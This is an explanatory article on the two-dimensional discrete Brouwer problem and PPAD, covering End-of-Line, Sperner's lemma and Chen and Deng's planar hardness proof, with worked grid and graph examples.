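# The two-dimensional discrete Brouwer problem and the PPAD-hardness proofs built on it

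## Search problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist

The two-dimensional discrete Brouwer problem (2D-Brouwer) is a search problem in computational complexity theory. Its input is a small circuit that colours the points of a huge square grid with three colours and follows a fixed rule on the boundary. A solution is a unit square whose four corners include all three colours. Such a square always exists, but nobody knows a fast way to find one. Chen and Deng proved in *On the Complexity of 2D Discrete Fixed Point Problem* (2006) that finding one is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, which also contains the problem of computing a Nash equilibrium, the best-known solution concept in game theory. Much of the interest in 2D-Brouwer comes from its use as a starting point for proofs that other problems, from simple-looking games to the division of a cake, are hard too.

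In a search problem, the input is an instance x, and the task is to find a y that stands in some fixed relation to x. The length of y must be at most polynomial in the length of x, and a computer must be able to check a proposed y in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the length of x. If every x has at least one such y, the problem is a total search problem. The class of total search problems is called TFNP. Factoring is an example, because every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation, and checking one is, as far as anyone knows, much easier than finding it. Finding the shortest tour through a set of cities is not an example, because although a shortest tour exists, there is no obvious quick way to check that a proposed tour is the shortest.

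*A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) illustrates totality with a maze that has one entrance, where the explorer has to find either a dead end or a fork. One of these always exists, because if there are no forks, the part of the maze reachable from the entrance is a single corridor, which must eventually reach a dead end.

Complexity theorists compare total search problems using reductions. A reduction from a source problem A to a target problem B consists of two functions, both computable in polynomial time. The instance map f turns an instance x of A into an instance f(x) of B. The solution map g turns any solution y of f(x) back into a solution of x, and applying it is called the decoding step. Anyone with a fast algorithm for B can then solve A quickly by applying f, running the algorithm, and applying g. So if A is hard, B is hard as well.

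Most of the work in designing such a reduction comes from the requirement that g handle any solution of f(x). The instance f(x) may have many solutions, and the designer cannot control which one an algorithm for B returns, so g must also work on solutions that the designer did not intend.

### Why NP-hardness does not fit

The usual way to argue that a problem is hard is to show that it is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Such an assignment is itself a proof of "yes". The class coNP contains the yes/no questions for which every "no" has a short proof. Nobody knows how to give short proofs in general that a formula has no satisfying assignment,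 and most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different.

Nimrod Megiddo found that total search problems are unlikely to be NP-hard. Goldberg sketches the argument. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, spells out the checking procedure and credits the result to Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou jointly. Suppose there were a reduction from SAT to a total search problem B, with a function g that converts solutions of B into answers for SAT. For each formula, g must return a satisfying assignment or, if there is none, the word "no". Now take an unsatisfiable formula φ.

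1. Since B is total, the instance f(φ) has a solution y, and y is short.
2. No satisfying assignment exists, so g has to turn y into "no".
3. Anyone who receives y can repeat the steps: compute f(φ), check that y solves it, run g and see "no". All of this takes polynomial time.
4. The check cannot go wrong on a satisfiable formula, because there g turns every solution into a satisfying assignment.

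So y is a short, checkable proof that φ is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula would have one, and since every problem in NP reduces to SAT, NP would equal coNP.

The argument fails at step 1 for an ordinary NP-complete target, because an unsatisfiable formula can map to an instance with no solution, in which case no y exists. The obstacle is therefore the guarantee that a solution exists. Goldberg notes that the problem becomes NP-complete when this guarantee is removed, for instance by requiring an equilibrium that pays each player at least some stated amount.

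This does not rule out an NP-hard total search problem, but the existence of one would imply NP = coNP, which few theorists expect to be true. A proof that NP ≠ coNP would rule it out and would also settle the P versus NP question, where P is the class of yes/no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. That question was still open in late November 2026, when *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

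Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument*, thought it unlikely that any total search problem is as hard as every other. No procedure can tell from the description of a checking program whether every input has a solution, so there is no clear way to build a single problem that takes all the total ones as its inputs. He instead sorted total problems by the kind of proof that guarantees their solutions, and gave each kind its own class with its own hardest problem.

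### End-of-Line and the class PPAD

For PPAD, the guarantee comes from a fact about directed graphs. If every vertex has at most one incoming edge and at most one outgoing edge, the graph consists of disjoint paths, cycles and isolated vertices. Each path has two ends, so if one endpoint is known, another must exist.

End-of-Line turns this fact into a search problem. The vertices are all 2ⁿ bit strings of length n. Two Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, describe the edges. The circuit S computes a proposed successor for each vertex and the circuit P a proposed predecessor. There is an edge from v to a different vertex w exactly when S(v) = w and P(w) = v, so the two circuits have to agree. A circuit signals a missing neighbour by returning the vertex itself. Every instance satisfies P(0ⁿ) = 0ⁿ ≠ S(0ⁿ), so no edge enters the all-zero string 0ⁿ. The task is to find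 a string x such that

P(S(x)) ≠ x, or S(P(x)) ≠ x and x ≠ 0ⁿ.

A string x is the end of a path if P(S(x)) ≠ x and the start of one if S(P(x)) ≠ x. If P(S(0ⁿ)) ≠ 0ⁿ, then 0ⁿ has no outgoing edge, so it is itself a solution and the instance is trivial.

Here is an instance with n = 3, with the eight strings 000 to 111 written as the numbers 0 to 7.

| v | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
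| S(v) | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| P(v) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The path starts at 0, which has an edge to 5 because S(0) = 5 and P(5) = 0. In the same way, 5 leads to 3, and 3 leads to 6. The path stops at 6 because S(6) = 6. The test gives the same result, since P(S(6)) = P(6) = 3, which is not 6.

The path from 0 had to stop. The graph has only eight vertices, so a path could go on for ever only by returning to a vertex it had already visited. But 5 and 3 already have their one allowed incoming edge, and 0 has none by assumption, so no edge out of 6 could lead back to them. The graph also has solutions that the walk from 0 never reaches. The edge from 2 to 7 is a separate path, so 2 and 7 are both solutions. The vertices 1 and 4 lead to each other and form a cycle, which has no ends, so neither is a solution.

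*Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) gives a proof that does not involve walking along the graph. Every edge leaves one vertex and enters one, so the total number of outgoing edges equals the total number of incoming edges. Vertex 0 has an outgoing edge and no incoming edge, so some other vertex must have more incoming edges than outgoing ones.

The counting proof doesn't show where that vertex is. The walk always finds it, but may take far too long. With n = 100, the two circuits may have only a few thousand gates, while the graph has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ vertices. If the path from 0ⁿ ran through all of them, a computer taking a billion steps a second would need around 40 trillion years to follow it. Checking the vertices one by one is no better in the worst case. Papadimitriou compares the walk to a chess player who has played an odd number of games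 and looks for another such player by visiting one opponent after another. The search always succeeds, but it may take as long as there have been games of chess.

An algorithm for End-of-Line does not have to follow the path. It may examine the gates of the circuits to look for a shortcut, and it may return any endpoint. This freedom matters because Papadimitriou showed that finding the particular endpoint connected to 0ⁿ (vertex 6 in the example, not 2 or 7) is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Such problems include all of NP and apparently many more.

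PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument, directed version", is the class of total search problems that reduce to End-of-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-Line reduces to it, since every problem in the class then reduces to it. A PPAD-hard problem that belongs to PPAD is PPAD-complete. These reductions allow only a single call to the target problem, but this restriction does not affect which problems are in PPAD. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* includes a proof that a total search problem solvable with many calls to End-of-Line, each depending on earlier answers, is still in PPAD.

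PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of intractability than NP-hardness, as Goldberg concedes. If P = NP, every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm, but this could also be true if P ≠ NP. Still, most researchers expect PPAD-complete problems to be hard, and *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) cites cryptographic support for that view.

### Succinct descriptions

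The difficulty of the search depends on how the graph is represented. The eight-vertex graph is easy to search when it is written out as a table, and so is a larger one. Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input, and a table with 2ⁿ columns is already exponentially long in n, so scanning the whole table counts as fast.

A succinct description is a small circuit that computes any single entry of an object too large to write out. In 2D-Brouwer, the object is a colouring of a grid with 2ⁿ points on each side, and the circuit takes 2n input bits, n for each coordinate. For n = 100, that means 200 input bits and about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ grid points. A computer can find the colour of any one point almost instantly but cannot go through them all. If the input were instead a list of all the colours, the problem would be trivial, because a computer could scan the grid until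 it found a three-coloured square.

Checking a proposed solution takes only four circuit evaluations in either problem. For the discrete Brouwer problem, the colouring circuit runs once for each corner of the proposed square. For End-of-Line, the four evaluations compute S(x), P(S(x)), P(x) and S(P(x)).

The circuit keeps the input short, and its generality is also the basis of Goldberg's informal argument that End-of-Line is hard. It can be any Boolean circuit, and unrestricted Boolean circuits seem very difficult for fast algorithms to analyse.

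### Fixed points and equilibria

By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem in the plane, every continuous map F from a filled-in square to itself has a point p with F(p) = p. The corresponding statement for a line segment is easy, and binary search finds the point. F(p) − p is at least zero at the left end and at most zero at the right end, so one can repeatedly halve the segment and keep a half where the sign changes. In the plane, F(p) − p is a vector rather than a number, and this method has no direct counterpart.

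In computation, the goal is usually to find an approximate fixed point, a point p where F(p) lies within some small distance ε of p. Roughgarden observes that if the number of dimensions and ε are both constant, and F stretches distances by at most a constant factor, it is enough to try a constant number of evenly spaced points. By the same reasoning, a planar problem of this kind can be hard only if ε shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n, where n is the length of the input, because otherwise it would be enough to try every point on a grid of polynomial size.

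In a two-player game, one player picks a row and the other a column, and two matrices A and B list their payoffs. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's options. If the players use mixed strategies x and y, their expected payoffs are xᵀAy and xᵀBy. The pair (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, that is, if xᵀAy ≥ x′ᵀAy for every x′ and xᵀBy ≥ xᵀBy′ for every y′. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

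The stag hunt is one of Goldberg's examples. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 8 each, a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who goes for a hare gets 1 regardless of what the other does. The game has an equilibrium where both hunt stag, another where both hunt hare, and a mixed one where each hunts stag with probability 1/8. In the mixed equilibrium, hunting stag yields 8 × 1/8 = 1 on average, the same as hunting hare. If both hunt stag with probability 0.13 instead, hunting stag yields 1.04 on average, and a hunter can gain about 0.035 by always choosing it. That pair of strategies is therefore an approximate equilibrium for ε = 0.035 but not an exact one.

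John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, a result that follows from Brouwer's theorem. Finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD. Roughgarden reports that with three or more players, finding an exact equilibrium appears to be strictly harder than any problem in PPAD, so PPAD results about these games concern approximate equilibria.

### What a good source problem must offer

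End-of-Line is PPAD-complete by definition, so in principle every PPAD-hardness proof could reduce from it directly. Such reductions are awkward because its vertices are bit strings with no geometry, while an equilibrium or a division of a cake consists of real numbers that vary continuously. It helps to reduce through an intermediate problem.

The source problem needs guaranteed solutions, because otherwise Megiddo's argument is an obstacle to the reduction. It should also have few variables, since they tend to reappear in the target. *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (Mehta, 2014) turns a fixed-point problem with k variables into a two-player game in which the matrix A + B has rank k + 1, so each extra variable in the source weakens the hardness result. Solutions should be recognisable from a small neighbourhood, because a target instance of reasonable size cannot check the whole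 of an exponentially large object. Finally, the source has to supply an arbitrary circuit in a form that the target can simulate, because, as Goldberg points out, the payoff tables of a game contain no obvious place for one.

2D-Brouwer has all four properties. A square with all three colours at its corners always exists, a grid point has only two coordinates, checking a solution requires only the colours of a square's four corners, and the circuit can assign any colours away from the boundary. Two is also the smallest dimension in which the problem could be PPAD-hard, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, because binary search solves the one-dimensional version in polynomial time.

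## The grid problem and why a three-coloured square must exist

An instance of 2D-Brouwer is a Boolean circuit that colours the points of the grid

{0, 1, …, 2ⁿ − 1} × {0, 1, …, 2ⁿ − 1}.

The circuit reads a point p = (p₁, p₂) as 2n bits and outputs a colour g(p), which is 0, 1 or 2. On the boundary of the grid the colours follow a fixed rule:

- g(p) = 2 if p₂ = 0, which covers the whole bottom side, including its two corners;
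- g(p) = 1 if p₁ = 0 and p₂ > 0, which covers the rest of the left side;
- g(p) = 0 at every other boundary point, which covers what remains of the top and right sides.

The circuit may give any colours to the points away from the boundary. The task is to output a point p such that all three colours appear among p, p + (1,0), p + (0,1) and p + (1,1), the corners of a unit square.

Mehta uses this definition. Chen and Deng, who introduced the problem, give colour 0 to the left side and colour 1 to the top and right, so colours 0 and 1 are swapped between the two papers.

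The boundary rule matters for totality because a circuit that gave every point colour 0 would have no three-coloured square. Checking all 4(2ⁿ − 1) boundary points for violations is infeasible, so the rule is usually built into the circuit. A few extra gates test whether p lies on the boundary and, if it does, overwrite the output with the prescribed colour. With these gates, every circuit of the right shape is a valid instance. *Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (2020) notes that the conditions can be enforced in this way, and Papadimitriou had already used a similar device, a subroutine that checks each colour before output and replaces an illegal one.

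### Colours as directions

The link to Brouwer's theorem is that each colour stands for a step on the grid:

| Colour | Direction vector | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, −1) | down and to the left |
| 1 | (1, 0) | right |
| 2 | (0, 1) | up |

Mehta's circuits output the step itself, as four bits Δ₁⁺, Δ₁⁻, Δ₂⁺ and Δ₂⁻. The step is (Δ₁⁺ − Δ₁⁻, Δ₂⁺ − Δ₂⁻). For colour 0 the two minus bits are 1 and the two plus bits are 0, for colour 1 only Δ₁⁺ is 1, and for colour 2 only Δ₂⁺ is 1. (Other papers label points with two bits, as in *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026), or with four arrows, as in *The Hairy Ball Problem is PPAD-Complete* (2019).)

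No step leads out of the grid. A point on the bottom side moves up, and a point on the rest of the left side moves right. The remaining boundary points move down and to the left, and they stay in the grid because both of their coordinates are at least 1. Interior points have a neighbour in every direction. So if H(p) is p plus the direction vector of p's colour, H maps the grid to itself, just as the map in Brouwer's theorem sends a filled-in square to itself.

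Unlike a continuous map, though, H has no fixed point, since none of the three vectors is zero. It escapes Brouwer's theorem by jumping: two neighbouring points can move in quite different directions. Suppose we remove the jumps by filling in the space between grid points with weighted averages of the vectors at nearby corners. If the weights on colours 0, 1 and 2 are α₀, α₁ and α₂, which add up to 1, the averaged vector is

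α₀(−1, −1) + α₁(1, 0) + α₂(0, 1) = (α₁ − α₀, α₂ − α₀).

This is zero only if all three weights equal 1/3. A fixed point of the averaged map must therefore have all three colours around it, and in this sense a three-coloured square is a discrete fixed point.

The vectors for two colours cannot come close to cancelling. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, use the same three vectors and note that any weighted average of two of them has a coordinate of absolute value at least 1/3. Weights of 2/3 on (1, 0) and 1/3 on (−1, −1) attain this bound, giving (1/3, −1/3). This margin is useful in reductions because a target problem usually guarantees only that the averaged vector is small rather than exactly zero.

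Papadimitriou sketches the standard proof of Brouwer's theorem, which uses Sperner-type colourings in the other direction, to get from discrete solutions to true fixed points. Given a continuous map F, we divide its domain into small triangles and colour each corner according to the direction in which F moves it. Some triangle then has all three colours. If we repeat this with finer and finer triangles, some subsequence of the centres of these three-coloured triangles converges. By continuity, F cannot move the limit point in any direction, so it is a fixed point.

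### A grid with four free points

The smallest grid with a sizeable interior has n = 2. It has 16 points, and the boundary rule settles 12 of them. Here are the colourings in which the four interior points all have colour 0, all have colour 1, and all have colour 2:

```
 interior 0      interior 1      interior 2

 1  0  0  0      1  0  0  0      1  0  0  0
 1  0  0  0      1  1  1  0      1  2  2  0
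 1  0  0  0      1  1  1  0      1  2  2  0
 2  2  2  2      2  2  2  2      2  2  2  2
```

Each grid has nine unit squares and exactly one solution. When the interior colour is 0, the solution is the lower-left square, whose corners have colours 2, 2, 0 and 1 (anticlockwise from the lower left). The solution is the lower-right square when the interior colour is 1, and the upper-left square when it is 2.

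These positions follow from the boundary colouring. On the boundary, colours 1 and 2 meet only near the lower-left corner, colours 0 and 2 only near the lower-right corner, and colours 0 and 1 only near the upper-left corner. If the interior is filled with one colour, the other two meet in only one place, so the solution has to be there. Changing that colour only moves the solution. The next argument shows that every colouring of the interior, however complicated, has a solution.

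### Walking through doors

Emanuel Sperner proved the underlying fact for triangles in 1928. In his lemma, a large triangle with corners coloured 0, 1 and 2 is cut into small triangles. Each point on a side of the large triangle must have one of the two colours at the ends of that side, and points in the interior can have any of the three colours. The lemma states that some small triangle has all three colours. The search problem 2D-Sperner is to find such a triangle when a circuit colours the points (x, y) with x, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ N, for an exponentially large N.

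The proof also works on the square grid. Cut every unit square into two triangles along the diagonal from its upper-left to its lower-right corner. Think of each triangle as a room, and call an edge a door if one of its ends has colour 1 and the other has colour 2. The number of doors depends only on the colours in the room:

- A triangle with all three colours has one door.
- A triangle with colours 1 and 2 but no 0 has two doors.
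- Any other triangle has no door.

The only door into the grid from outside is the edge between (0,0), which has colour 2, and (0,1), which has colour 1. A walk enters there and leaves each room through its second door, if it has one. The walk cannot get back outside, because the only door to the outside is the one it came in by. It also cannot return to a room it has passed through, because it has already used both of that room's doors. So the walk must stop, like a path in End-of-Line, and it can stop only in a room with one door. That room is a three-coloured triangle, and the square containing it is a solution.

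In the grid with interior colour 2, the walk enters the lower-left square, crosses its diagonal, and climbs through the square above in the same way. It then crosses the diagonal of the upper-left square and reaches its sixth room, the triangle with corners (0,3), (1,2) and (1,3), which have colours 1, 2 and 0.

Counting doors proves the slightly stronger result that every colouring has an odd number of three-coloured triangles. The sum of the number of doors over all rooms counts each door between two rooms twice and the entrance once, so it is odd. Rooms with two doors contribute an even amount, so the number of rooms with one door is odd, and these rooms are the three-coloured triangles.

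Sperner's original setting needs one more step, because the colours along a side of the large triangle may alternate and create several entrances. The number of entrances is always odd, so the counting proof still works, but a path that enters through one might leave through another. Papadimitriou attaches a strip of long triangles along that side so that only one entrance remains. 2D-Brouwer doesn't need the strip because of its strict boundary rule.

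### From the walk to End-of-Line

The walk looks much like following a path in End-of-Line, and turning one into the other takes little work. Each edge of the graph still needs a direction, which a computer must be able to work out locally, without knowing where the walk began.

The colours give each door a direction. The walker enters the grid with colour 1 on the left and colour 2 on the right. When a room has two doors, they share a corner, and the walker keeps that corner on the same side while turning around it. Colour 1 therefore stays on the left, and colour 2 on the right, at every later door. Each door can then be one-way, open only in the direction that has colour 1 on the left, so a room with two doors has one way in and one way out.

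The End-of-Line instance has a vertex for each triangle and one for the outside. There are 2(2ⁿ − 1)² triangles, so strings of 2n + 1 bits are enough to name every vertex, and the all-zero string can stand for the outside.

1. Given a triangle, S computes the colours of its three corners with three copies of the colouring circuit.
2. If the triangle has a door leading out, S returns the triangle behind that door. Otherwise it returns the triangle it was given.
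3. P does the same with the door leading in. For the first triangle of the walk, it returns the all-zero string.
4. On the all-zero string, S returns the first triangle and P returns the string itself, so the outside is the known start of a path.
5. Both circuits return any unused string unchanged, which makes it an isolated vertex and not a solution.

Every endpoint other than the outside is a three-coloured triangle, and the decoding step returns the lower-left corner of the square that contains it. The two circuits are a little larger than three copies of the original one. This is a reduction from 2D-Brouwer to End-of-Line, so 2D-Brouwer is in PPAD. Papadimitriou used the same construction to show that 2D-Sperner is in PPAD, and extended it to every fixed number of dimensions above two. The hardness proof needs a reduction in the opposite direction, from End-of-Line to 2D-Brouwer.

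Papadimitriou's result about the endpoint connected to 0ⁿ has a counterpart on the grid. In *The Complexity of the Path-following Solutions of Two-dimensional Sperner/Brouwer Functions*, Goldberg (2015) showed that finding the particular square where the walk from the entrance ends is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. His walk moves between whole squares. A square whose corners alternate between colours 1 and 2 has four doors, so he has to give it two vertices in the graph to let two paths pass through. Dividing the square with a diagonal avoids this, because each triangle has only two doors.

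The one-way doors also divide the three-coloured triangles into ends and starts of paths. At an end, the walker has colour 1 on the left, colour 2 on the right and colour 0 ahead, so the colours 0, 1, 2 run anticlockwise around the triangle. At a start they run clockwise. Deng, Qi and colleagues (2011), in *Discrete Fixed Points*, give clockwise triangles the sign +1 and anticlockwise ones −1, and recall a standard lemma that the boundary colours alone determine the sum of the signs. Under the boundary rule of 2D-Brouwer the sum is always −1, because the path from the outside ends in the grid but does not start there, which leaves one more end than starts.

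The search seems to get harder when only the end of a path counts as a solution. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) discusses the class PPADS, which has this restriction but is otherwise defined like PPAD. PPADS contains PPAD, and nobody has shown that the two are equal. Sperner's problem is PPADS-complete when only triangles of one sign count as solutions.

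### Squares and triangles

The existence proof shows that a three-coloured triangle exists, while 2D-Brouwer requires only a three-coloured square. Such a square has four corners, so two of them share a colour. Whether one of the triangles that the triangulation cuts from the square has all three colours depends on which corners share a colour.

If it sits on neighbouring corners, the square contains exactly one three-coloured triangle whichever diagonal cuts it. If it sits on opposite corners, the choice of diagonal matters. Here is a colouring of the 4 by 4 grid in which this happens:

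```
 1  0  0  0
 1  0  2  0
 1  1  0  0
 2  2  2  2
```

The central square has colour 1 at its lower left, colour 2 at its upper right, and colour 0 at the other two corners. If the diagonal from upper left to lower right splits the square, the triangles have colours 0, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 2, so neither is three-coloured. If the other diagonal splits it, both triangles have all three colours, but the colours run clockwise in one and anticlockwise in the other, so the signs cancel.

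The grid has one more solution, the middle square of the bottom row, which contains one three-coloured triangle whichever way the diagonals run. That makes two three-coloured squares, so the parity result for triangles does not hold for squares. The whole grid has one three-coloured triangle if the diagonals run from upper left to lower right, and three if they run the other way. The signs of the triangles sum to −1 in both cases.

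Kontogiannis and colleagues show that a vector field obtained by averaging over triangles is zero, and so has a fixed point, exactly at the centres of the three-coloured triangles. The central square therefore contains either no zero or two zeros of opposite sign, depending on which diagonal divides it into triangles. The choice of diagonal is independent of the colouring.

Chen and Deng write 2D-Brouwer* for the version of the problem on the same grid whose solutions are three-coloured triangles of a fixed orientation, with the long side running from upper left to lower right. Every such triangle lies in a three-coloured square, but a square like the central one above contains no such triangle and gives no obvious clue about where to find one. The square problem could therefore be easier, since it has possibly many more solutions. Chen and Deng raised this possibility and had to rule it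 out before their hardness result for triangles could apply to squares.

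## Proof that the planar problem is PPAD-complete

The hardness proof must turn an arbitrary End-of-Line instance into a grid colouring in which every three-coloured square reveals an endpoint of the graph. Drawing the graph directly on the grid is not enough, because paths in the plane can cross. If each path is a thin strip of two colours on a background of the third, all three colours meet where a strip ends, but they could also meet at a crossing, where there is no endpoint.

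In 1994 Papadimitriou carried out the plan in three dimensions, where paths can pass each other without crossing. The planar case stayed open until 2006, when Chen and Deng found a way to handle the crossings. They published the journal version in *Theoretical Computer Science* in November 2009.

### Tubes in a cube

In the spatial problem, 3D-Sperner, a circuit colours the points of a fine grid in a cube with four colours, 0 to 3, subject to a boundary rule. A solution is a small cube whose corners include all four colours. In Papadimitriou's reduction from End-of-Line, almost every point has colour 0. Colours 1, 2 and 3 appear on three faces of the cube and inside tubes. Each tube is divided lengthwise into three sectors, one for each of these colours. The three colours meet along the core of the tube, which a wall about ten grid steps thick separates from colour 0. All four colours therefore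 meet only where a tube stops. Each tube has a direction, because the colours 1, 2, 3 run clockwise when one looks forwards along it.

Papadimitriou lays out the graph using two perpendicular lines near opposite faces of the cube. On one line, every vertex that has a neighbour gets a short piece of tube. On the other, every pair (i, j) has a reserved place. If the graph has an edge from i to j, one straight tube runs from vertex i to the place of (i, j), and another runs from there to vertex j. The places are far enough apart that these connecting tubes never come near each other.

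The layout reserves a route for every edge the graph might have, so it is a drawing of the complete graph, in which every two vertices are neighbours. A complete graph with five or more vertices cannot be drawn in the plane without crossings.

Unlike a complete graph, an End-of-Line graph consists of separate paths and cycles, so anyone who can see all of it can draw it in the plane without crossings. Papadimitriou recognised that this does not help, because the circuit must compute the colour of each point from local information, whereas a drawing without crossings depends on the structure of the whole graph.

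He therefore listed the planar case as an open question. If it were not PPAD-complete, the problem would be easy in one dimension, PPAD-complete in three, and somewhere in between in two. Chen and Deng say he conjectured that the planar problem might not be complete, which is slightly stronger than the statement in the 1994 paper. They also mention a result by Friedl and colleagues for surfaces that resemble the plane only locally, but its proof again embeds a complete graph. Chen and Deng's own idea was to let the drawing differ from the graph.

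### Step 1: drawing the graph with crossings

Let N be the number of vertices, so N = 2ⁿ for an End-of-Line instance on n-bit strings, and number the vertices from 0 to N − 1. Vertex i sits at the point (0, 6i), so all the vertices lie on the left side of the drawing. An edge from i to j follows this route:

1. It runs right along row 6i, from (0, 6i) to column 3(Ni + j).
2. It follows that column up or down to row 6j + 3.
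3. It runs left along row 6j + 3 to column 0.
4. It goes down three steps to (0, 6j).

Only an edge leaving i can use row 6i, only an edge entering j can use row 6j + 3, and each column is reserved for a single pair (i, j). Since each vertex has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge, no two routes share a segment. They can only cross at right angles, at points whose coordinates are both multiples of 3.

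At each crossing, Chen and Deng delete the four unit segments that meet there and reconnect the loose ends. The route that arrives horizontally now leaves vertically, and vice versa. Each route cuts the corner through a diagonal neighbour of the crossing point, so the two turn away from each other and no longer touch. This is the only way to rejoin the four ends that avoids a crossing and keeps the direction of the arrows. Crossings are at least three steps apart, which leaves room for the cut corners.

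Take N = 3, with an edge from 0 to 2 and another from 2 to 1. In the graph this is a single path, 0 → 2 → 1. The two routes are

- 0 → 2: (0,0) → (6,0) → (6,15) → (0,15) → (0,12);
- 2 → 1: (0,12) → (21,12) → (21,9) → (0,9) → (0,6).

The first route climbs column 6 and crosses the second twice, at (6,9) and (6,12). At (6,9), the first route arrives from below and the second from the right. After the reconnection, the route from below leaves to the left, through (5,8), and the route from the right leaves upwards, through (7,10). At (6,12), the second route is heading right, so the route from below now leaves to the right, through (7,11), and the one from the left leaves upwards, through (5,13). The result has three pieces:

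| Piece | Course |
|---|---|
| Path from vertex 0 to vertex 1 | (0,0) → (6,0) → (6,8) → (5,8) → (5,9) → (0,9) → (0,6) |
| Closed loop | (7,9) → (7,10) → (6,10) → (6,11) → (7,11) → (7,12) → (21,12) → (21,9) → (7,9) |
| Closed loop through vertex 2 | (0,12) → (5,12) → (5,13) → (6,13) → (6,15) → (0,15) → (0,12) |

Vertex 2 was halfway along the path but now lies on a loop, and the path from vertex 0 goes directly to vertex 1. The path's endpoints are still vertices 0 and 1.

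A reconnection happens only at a crossing, and no vertex lies on a crossing, so every vertex keeps its incoming and outgoing edges. The reconnection joins each incoming end at the crossing to an outgoing one, so it creates no new endpoints. Therefore (0, 6k) is an endpoint in the drawing exactly when k is an endpoint in the graph, and both are the same type of endpoint (start or end).

The drawing is exponentially large, with about 3N² columns and 6N rows, so a small circuit has to be able to compute any part of it. Suppose the circuit needs to know what happens at the point (3a, 3b), away from column 0:

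- Column 3a belongs to the pair (i, j) with a = Ni + j, and a division recovers i and j. The circuit tests whether S(i) = j and P(j) = i, and then whether row 3b lies between the two ends of the vertical stretch.
- If b is even, row 3b belongs to the edge leaving vertex b/2. The circuit uses S to find where that edge goes, and so how far to the right the route extends.
- If b is odd, the row belongs to the edge entering vertex (b − 1)/2, and P plays the corresponding part.

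If both a vertical and a horizontal route pass through the point, it is a crossing, and the circuit applies the reconnection. All this takes a few calls to S and P. The circuit never has to determine which long path a segment belongs to, which is how Chen and Deng avoid the difficulty that Papadimitriou described. Finding an endpoint other than the known start in such a drawing is already PPAD-complete, even though the graph is now part of a fixed planar grid.

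### Step 2: colouring the paths

The next step turns the drawing into an instance of 2D-Sperner. Chen and Deng enlarge it threefold and move it away from the sides of the big triangle, so that the point (u₁, u₂) becomes (3u₁ + 3, 3u₂ + 3). Each unit segment now covers four grid points. Chen and Deng number the colours differently, but in the numbering used for 2D-Brouwer here the rule is:

- points on a path or loop have colour 2;
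- points immediately to its left, as seen by someone following the arrows, have colour 1;
- all other points, including those immediately to its right, have colour 0.

Here is a path that consists of one unit segment and runs from left to right:

```
 0  0  0  0  0  0  0  0
 0  1  1  1  1  1  1  0
 0  0  2  2  2  2  0  0
 0  0  0  0  0  0  0  0
```

Along the middle of the strip, a row of 1s lies on a row of 2s, with background 0s above the 1s and below the 2s. No unit square there contains all three colours, because a square spans only two rows. The only three-coloured squares are the two at the ends of the row of 2s, where a 0 meets both other colours. Each contains one three-coloured triangle. Under the direction rule for triangles, the left triangle is a start and the right one is an end.

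The colouring also works where the path bends. The row of 1s follows the inside of a left turn and the outside of a right turn, where it includes the point diagonally opposite the corner. Loops produce no three-coloured triangles because they have no ends. After the enlargement, separate stretches of path are at least three steps apart, which leaves room for a row of side points on each. Without it, the cut corners at neighbouring crossings would be only one step apart and their strips would collide.

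The start of the path from vertex 0 must not count as a solution. Chen and Deng therefore extend the path's strip to the left side of the triangle, where the lowest four points have colour 2 and those above them have colour 1, so that the strip has no open end there.

Any 2D-Sperner instance fits into the square grid of 2D-Brouwer if its corners have colour 2 at the lower left, 1 at the upper left and 0 at the lower right. It is enough to add a column of 1s on the left and a row of 2s at the bottom, and to fill the rest of the square with 0s. The left side of the triangle has only colours 1 and 2, the bottom side only 0 and 2, and the sloping side only 0 and 1, so none of the additions creates a three-coloured triangle. For the strip colouring, the lower-left corner of the grid looks like this:

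```
 1  1  0  0  0  0  0
 1  1  1  1  1  1  1
 1  2  2  2  2  2  2
 1  2  0  0  0  0  0
 1  2  0  0  0  0  0
 1  2  0  0  0  0  0
 2  2  2  2  2  2  2
```

The walk through doors between colours 1 and 2 enters at the bottom left, goes up between the first two columns, and turns right. It then follows the strip with colour 1 on its left, tracing the drawn path from vertex 0.

The colouring circuit is still small. To colour a point, it examines the few segments of the drawing that could be close enough to affect the colour, and checks whether the point is on one of them or directly to the left of one. The arrows on these segments determine which side is left, even if the loop is exponentially long.

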